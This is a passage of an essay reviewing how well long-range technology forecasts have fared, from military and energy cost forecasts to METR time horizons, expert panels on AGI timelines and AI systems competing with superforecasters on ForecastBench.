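Kott and Perconti assessed 81 forecasts from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its tests as a working prototype, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

Kott and Perconti dealt with vague wording in several ways. They left out sources whose predictions were too broad to grade and reworded the remaining predictions as plain assertions. If a writer had said that a technology might exist if some line of research succeeded, the graders saw only the claim that it would exist. Graders could also give partial credit, and most gave 0.5 to the prediction that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing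 view instead of the average and gave extra weight to the graders who knew the field best.

Some of these choices made the forecasters look worse, because a prediction that something might happen counted as wrong if it didn't. Others made them look better. The study ignored important technologies that nobody in the sample had predicted, which Kott and Perconti regard as perhaps its most serious limitation. The sources also contradicted one another. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have electromagnetic guns, so one of the two had to be right.

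The result also depends on what counts as success. Of the same 81 statements, 81 percent earned at least half marks, and 89 percent described directions of research that were still active and promising, a standard that a forecast can meet even if nobody has built the machine it predicted.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 percent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap may come from how the two studies treated dates. Fye's team required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 had to come true between 1994 and 2006, so a machine that arrived in 1990 counted as a failure, though Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. If this explains the gap, forecasters are much better at predicting that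 something will exist by a distant date than at predicting when it will appear. But the studies also used different forecasts and different judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kott and Perconti also mention a 1981 study that predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years and nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

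### Why the record is hard to read

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was difficult to learn much from past attempts.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One forecast from 1964 was that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this might have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. Whether a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 was correct depends on what counts as a city, and the researchers he commissioned could not find figures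 for exactly that year.

Even when a forecast is precise and the data are good, someone has to decide how close the forecast must be to count as correct. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3 percent too high. But the concentration was already about 327 in 1972, so the predicted rise was about a quarter too large.

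Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. Their forecasts also usually lack a baseline, such as a poll of educated people asked the same questions at the time. Accuracy alone does not show skill, because a forecaster can be right by making safe predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their answers. Few studies can show why one forecaster did better than another, and even a good study may cover questions unlike those a grant-maker faces.

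### Bombs and borders over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various countries' borders were to change.

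The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
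| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had half the error of the base rate when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave a probability of 72 percent to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, adds that decision-makers should have preferred the specialists' forecasts whatever level of risk they chose to act on. In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than other educated people, and by 25 years neither group did much better than the base rate.

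The sample is small. The successes at 25 years come from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and two of these count twice because forecasters assessed them in both 1988 and 1997. Forecasters gave probabilities in steps of 10 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to ask about things that change slowly, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A nuclear war before 2022 would have badly damaged the specialists' scores, because they had considered one less likely than the other forecasters had.

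The study also provides little evidence about whether people can predict inventions. The atomic bomb had existed for 43 years by 1988, and forecasters had to judge which governments would want one and be able to build it. This required only concepts that people already had, so Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments give no reason to expect the forecasters to fail. Their success is evidence only against the broader claim that nobody can say anything useful about events 25 years away.

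### Falling costs as a random walk with a trend

Rate forecasts are easier to test because many technologies have long price records. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of each cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, their basic model is

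y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the trend, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. This is a random walk, because the shocks accumulate. If a factory fire makes chips more expensive this year, the forecast for later years starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old path.

To forecast the cost h years ahead, start from the latest value and add h times the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

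- There will be h more shocks, each with a variance of K², which together contribute hK².
- The estimated trend is itself uncertain, with a variance of K²/m. An error in the trend is repeated every year, so it is multiplied by h and contributes h²K²/m.

The variance of the error is therefore

K² × (h + h²/m)

For a forecaster with 20 yearly changes to work from, the part in brackets is:

| Years ahead (h) | From future shocks (h) | From the estimated trend (h²/20) | Total | Standard deviation |
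|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 3.9 × K |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 11.0 × K |

Looking four times as far ahead makes the variance eight times as large and the typical error about 2.8 times as large. At 10 years most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks, but at 40 years most of it comes from not knowing the trend. (K also has to be estimated. Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or about 1.12 here.)

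For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15. With 20 yearly changes, the basic model gives these forecasts of the price as a share of today's:

- In 10 years the best estimate is 37 percent, and the 95 percent range is about 12 to 118 percent.
- In 40 years the best estimate is 1.8 percent, and the range is about 0.07 to 49 percent.

The ends of the 40-year range differ by a factor of about 700, so it is almost useless to someone who needs to know the price. But the chance that panels will cost more than they do today falls from about 4 percent at 10 years to less than 1 percent at 40. So although a particular price becomes harder to predict as the horizon lengthens, it becomes safer to predict that panels will be cheaper. This happens whenever the trend is strong enough compared with the noise.

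Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from each point in the past, using only the previous six years of prices. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as in the basic model, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this, they calculated in 2015 that solar panels had about a 5 percent chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

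Their sample favours trends that lasted. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones to drop. The 40-year calculation also goes well beyond the 20 years they tested, and even within those 20 years, progress at the longer horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

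### Trends against expert judgment

Another way to extend a trend is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's forecast best. The advantage of Wright's law over a simple trend over time is small. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

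Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* finds that the price of battery packs falls by 28 percent each time production doubles, and that production has grown by 60 percent a year. It projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, down from about $100 in 2024. If production kept growing by 60 percent a year until 2050, the same law would give a price of about 30 cents, so the projection presumably assumes much slower growth. The law's close fit to past prices is no evidence of when growth will slow.

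Extending past trends seems to predict technology costs better than asking experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds of forecast with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' central estimates were closer, and their ranges contained the actual cost more often. For 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which would earn a good interval score only if the experts also knew more. Nearly all forecasts from both methods underestimated progress. The experts' battery forecasts pointed to about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024.

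Such pessimism may be specific to recent energy technologies, which governments have heavily supported. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Laura Diaz Anadon, one of Meng's co-authors, warns that the comparison covers a single period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Correcting those forecasts for pessimism would have made them worse.

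Experts may be more useful if they answer questions about what they can observe. In a 2024 study, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be customised for each site. The researchers then used data on similar technologies to turn the answers into rates of cost reduction. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. The history of these technologies was already known, so the method has yet to be shown to work on new ones.

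A model can also give a range that is too narrow if its structure is wrong. *The structure of technological learning* finds that projections for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, differ substantially even when they assume the same learning rate, depending, for instance, on whether a company in one country learns from factories in another. Trends can also change speed. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but has fallen faster with each doubling since about 2010.

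### Which forecasts get counted

People mostly remember forecasts that were strikingly right or strikingly wrong. Du Maurier's cartoon of a couple talking to their daughter on a screen is famous because video calls exist. Kott and Perconti mention that the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 when that year arrived, but they know of nobody who has scored them systematically. Muehlhauser complains that both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting rely on such examples.

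If enough people make forecasts, someone can easily build a good record by luck. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten independent predictions, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true. On average, about one person will get seven or more right. A journalist who later looks for successful forecasters will find that person and overlook the other 999.

Checking a complete list avoids this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer Albright's 45 percent to any collection of anecdotes. But the lists themselves are selective, because publishers choose books by well-known futurists and researchers leave out forecasts they can't grade.

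Keeping vague forecasts in a study introduces its own bias. Suppose two equally knowledgeable forecasters are each right about half of their definite predictions. One makes 100 definite predictions and scores 50 percent. The other makes 60 definite predictions and 40 vague ones, such as "automation will have advanced further", and scores 70 percent because the judges generously mark all the vague ones as correct. A comparison of general and detailed forecasts is therefore fair only if the general ones have clear terms.

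### How far the pattern fits the arguments

Existence forecasts did moderately well in these studies. Kahn and Wiener were right about nearly half of a bold list, and the military forecasters were right about roughly three-quarters of theirs. They could not have done this well if technology 30 years ahead were unknowable. However, their success varied by field in a way that the philosophical arguments do not predict. Kahn and Wiener did best in computing, which one might expect to be the hardest field to foresee because new concepts seem especially important there. The military forecasts similarly earned an average mark of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects.

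Kott and Perconti cite Albright's explanation that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. Farmer and Lafond's figures support this. The cost of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year, and this trend was twice as large as the typical random variation from year to year. For solar panels, the trend was two-thirds as large as the variation, and for aluminium it was a quarter as large. A forecaster who extended the transistor trend could have expected computing to become cheap enough for offices and homes. But "pervasive business use of computers" is also a much more general forecast than "ground-based missile defence", and nobody seems to have tested how much of the difference in accuracy comes from wording.

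There is less evidence on content forecasts, but some that used existing concepts succeeded, so naming a mechanism is not always a mistake. Kahn and Wiener suggested that "light pipes" might carry cheap worldwide communication, a year after Charles Kao and George Hockham had proposed sending messages through glass fibres. Several of the most accurate forecasts of military technologies also named a mechanism, such as a weapon that emits a burst of microwaves.

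MacIntyre's argument is about mechanisms that need a new concept. These lists can't test it, because a forecaster can't list what she can't describe. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a secret key, is essential to online shopping, but nobody published the idea until 1976. A study that grades only the predictions people made in 1967 won't count this omission as an error. The forecasters therefore did worse than their scores suggest, by an amount nobody has measured.

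Forecasts of how people would use new machines seem to have done worse than forecasts of the machines themselves, as Kauffman's argument suggests they would. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 book of predictions for 2018. She found that most of the predicted machines existed, but that most had had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". This is one reader's judgment, made without a scoring system. In a simpler example from Kay, automated grocery stores were technically feasible by 1998, but shoppers did not want them.

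Rate forecasts have the best evidence behind them, partly because their past errors show how wide the next range should be. Those errors include the effects of unforeseen discoveries, which happened throughout the period that Farmer and Lafond studied. The trends were still useful, so a forecaster can estimate how much future knowledge will disturb a price even if she can't describe that knowledge.

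A rate forecast can stay accurate after the quantity it tracks has stopped mattering, as with telephone lines per household. Even a perfect forecast in 1945 of the price of vacuum tubes, the glass valves then used in computers, would have been little help in predicting the cost of a computer in the 1960s, because computer makers had switched to transistors by then.

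## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts about AI are almost as old as the field, so some of their deadlines passed decades ago. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. When a computer first proved an important new theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few people outside that branch of algebra had been waiting for the answer. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is still not true.

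Simon had the concepts he needed, since everyone knows what work is. He had seen programs do things that people find hard, such as proving theorems, and he expected the rest to follow. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the things people find easy had turned out to be difficult for programs. Programs could match adults at draughts but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around.

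### Dates worked out from hardware

Moravec based his own forecast on the price of computing. He estimated how much calculation a program needs to do the work of the retina, scaled this up to the whole brain, and extended the trend in prices to predict when a machine that powerful would be affordable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but his estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times higher.

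| Forecast | Calculations per second | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: $10 million machine before 2010 | 10^13 | A $5 million cluster at Virginia Tech got there in 2003 |
| Moravec: $1,000 machine by 2030 | 10^13 | Graphics cards got there by 2017 |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 machine by 2019 | 2 × 10^16 | Graphics cards in 2019 were more than 1,000 times slower |

Moravec forecast the rate of hardware progress well, if anything too cautiously. But the Virginia Tech cluster had the computing power he thought a human mind needed, and it showed no sign of having a mind. His forecast of human-level AI also assumed that somebody would work out what to run on cheap hardware soon after it became affordable, and the price of computing is no evidence for that.

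Kurzweil was wrong about the hardware, but he may turn out to be right that a computer will pass for human in conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that one would do so in a Turing test before the end of 2029. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so it is still open.

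At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive. It was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates, a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028. If we count from the start of 2012, these imply a median of about 2027 and an 80 percent range from 2021 to 2036. The forecast was imprecise about the date, but anyone could later score it.

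The meaning of "human-level" is still unclear, though. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked them to design new tests for its researchers. METR's staff did not think any of the designs were useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Legg's distribution does not specify whether such a system counts as human-level.

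### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts that come with probabilities and clear questions are easier to assess. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI then achieved:

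| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. But the four misses have much the same cause, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to get all four wrong.

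The forecasters were too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events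 that did not happen.

The olympiad result also surprised mathematicians. Few had expected programs to get that good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

In 2022 nobody could have described in detail how the winning systems would work. Researchers had already published the idea of getting a model to write out its reasoning, but not the training methods that later made this so effective. Forecasters could have avoided the surprise without knowing these details, because they only had to judge whether some AI would win gold, yes or no. A superforecaster who gave this a 2.3 percent chance made the same mistake as Millikan did about atomic energy, by being almost certain that no method would work in time, including methods she had never heard of.

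### What people expected of 2025

Forecasts for a single year leave less time for new ideas to matter. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of 2025, and 421 did so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, analysed the results:

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
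| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
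| Americans who consider computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. Some participants pointed out that AI companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, so these forecasts, like Moore's law, partly predicted what an industry was trying to do. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Among the few dozen people who explained their answers, some said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

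The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that, as the more optimistic participants would have done, gives $19.2 billion, which closes less than a quarter of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. Revenue grew almost fivefold, an outcome that forecasters could have imagined without any new concept.

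The participants also gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger posed by its models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the question never got an answer.

These forecasters were unusually excited and worried about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. This half and those who expected it later did about equally well on the questions about 2025, so the survey gives no reason to trust either group about 2030. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that they are little help in predicting when machines will replace workers.

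### What an expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel will decide by majority whether this has happened, so borderline cases can be settled.

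The results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are easy to misread. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert thinks there is only an 80 percent chance of that. Combining the medians, which is slightly rough, gives:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
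|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057. The gap between the earliest and latest dates matters more than that estimate, since a person starting work today would have about 13 years of her career before AGI if the earliest date is right, and nearly all of it if the latest is.

It is too early to score these forecasts, but they have already changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 is "technology of the millennium", like farming. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

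### Following the trend, and choosing which one

Forecasters who distrust their own judgment can extend a trend instead. The best-known trend in AI comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which proposed a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then test an AI system on the same tasks. If the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

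In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. That trend gives, for 20 months later,

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Some people had noticed in early 2025 that recent models were improving faster than the long-run trend. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives 32 hours, which is much closer to the reported 27.

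Extending the trend worked only for forecasters who chose the right stretch of the past, and the expert panel seems to have chosen the wrong one. In spring 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 percent of the time were an hour and a half long. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

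Forecasters can also react too strongly to recent news. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The next month a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to over 100. The measurement that changed her mind had a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as she noted, and was compatible with both forecasts. Judging by the 27 hours reported in November, her first forecast was excellent and the revision made it worse. However, METR might still report a higher figure before the year ends, and she was guessing about horizons she doubted anyone could measure. In an informal poll, METR's staff gave on average a 68 percent chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end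 of 2026 and a 29 percent chance that it would pass 32, which also looks good.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar change of pace. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. Starting from the first reasoning model's score of about 137, a rise of 14 points a year would lead to about 167 in November 2026, and a rise of 6 points a year to about 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174, roughly six months ahead of the faster trend.

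Reasoning models show that an unforeseen idea can change the slope of a trend while the quantity being forecast remains meaningful. Farmer and Lafond's cost-trend model treats the slope as uncertain but fixed, so a forecaster who relies on it for AI will give ranges that are too narrow.

The slope may change again. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on the training that had produced the speed-up. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of another METR study, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI is doing some of the research. If so, AI capabilities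 now help determine their own growth, and past growth is a weaker guide to future growth.

### What the time horizon leaves out

Even if the trend continues, it is unclear what an extra hour of time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than those that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

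METR's time horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but the horizons could rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

Work inside companies is messier than test problems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate based on the Epoch index, which put the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate however good the system was. But the estimate looks too high even by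 METR's standards, because METR's longest horizons in November were about 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate, and the 80 percent horizon has to be shorter.

A forecaster could therefore be right about the time horizon but wrong by a factor of a hundred about how much work she can hand over to AI. Trend extrapolation was never meant to predict the amount of work, so this error would not be a failure of the method.

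### Which problems would fall

Mathematics provides the clearest examples of events that nobody could have specifically predicted from a trend line. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 63 percent of the 372 solutions were complete. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis.

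Survey participants predicted FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 to within a percentage point. They could not have worked out from those scores that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled about eleven months later, because nobody knew how hard it was for a machine. The best evidence was discouraging. Around August 2026, a comment on Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in a special FrontierMath collection, and that OpenAI had tried the Millennium Prize Problems without success.

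Extrapolating from the record of solved problems would have been even less useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, when fewer than one a year was resolved. The count changed so abruptly because a problem is either solved or unsolved, so steady improvement in AI systems doesn't affect the count until they become good enough, and then many problems may be solved at around the same time. METR was still cautious in August, when its *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) described faster progress in mathematics as likely but hard to measure.

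In the October results, OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it tried. Someone could then reasonably have predicted that it would make progress on about 90 of another thousand similar problems. But the 9 percent rate was a surprise, since OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent on a different set.

The content of the proofs was even harder to foresee, but not always because it required new concepts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer knew the trick better than almost anyone but had not thought of using it on those problems. His example is closer to Kauffman's new uses for old parts than to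 MacIntyre's wheel. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction".

A general forecast did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2026, that is only 4 percent for 2026. The experts were right to think the event likely, but it came much sooner than they expected.

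Some of the panel's optimists were also right for the wrong reason. They cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. A different problem was solved, with help from another company's model. One sceptic quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the seven problems. That was a confident claim about every possible method, and it was proved wrong 17 months later.

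### AI systems as forecasters

The best forecasters may in future be AI systems. ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists the median dates as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

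Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. Comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 41 percent of the time. This is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove that they are equal.

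Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score came from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also objected that the AI systems had answered different questions from the people. The Forecasting Research Institute had mentioned the age of the human scores among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

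A more interesting objection is that the forecasters could see the answer that other people had given. On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current market price, which works as a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what somebody would score by simply copying it. Higher is better here, and always answering 50 percent scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
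|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters also saw the price, so failing to beat it is not a weakness specific to machines. But a high score on these questions partly reflects the market price.

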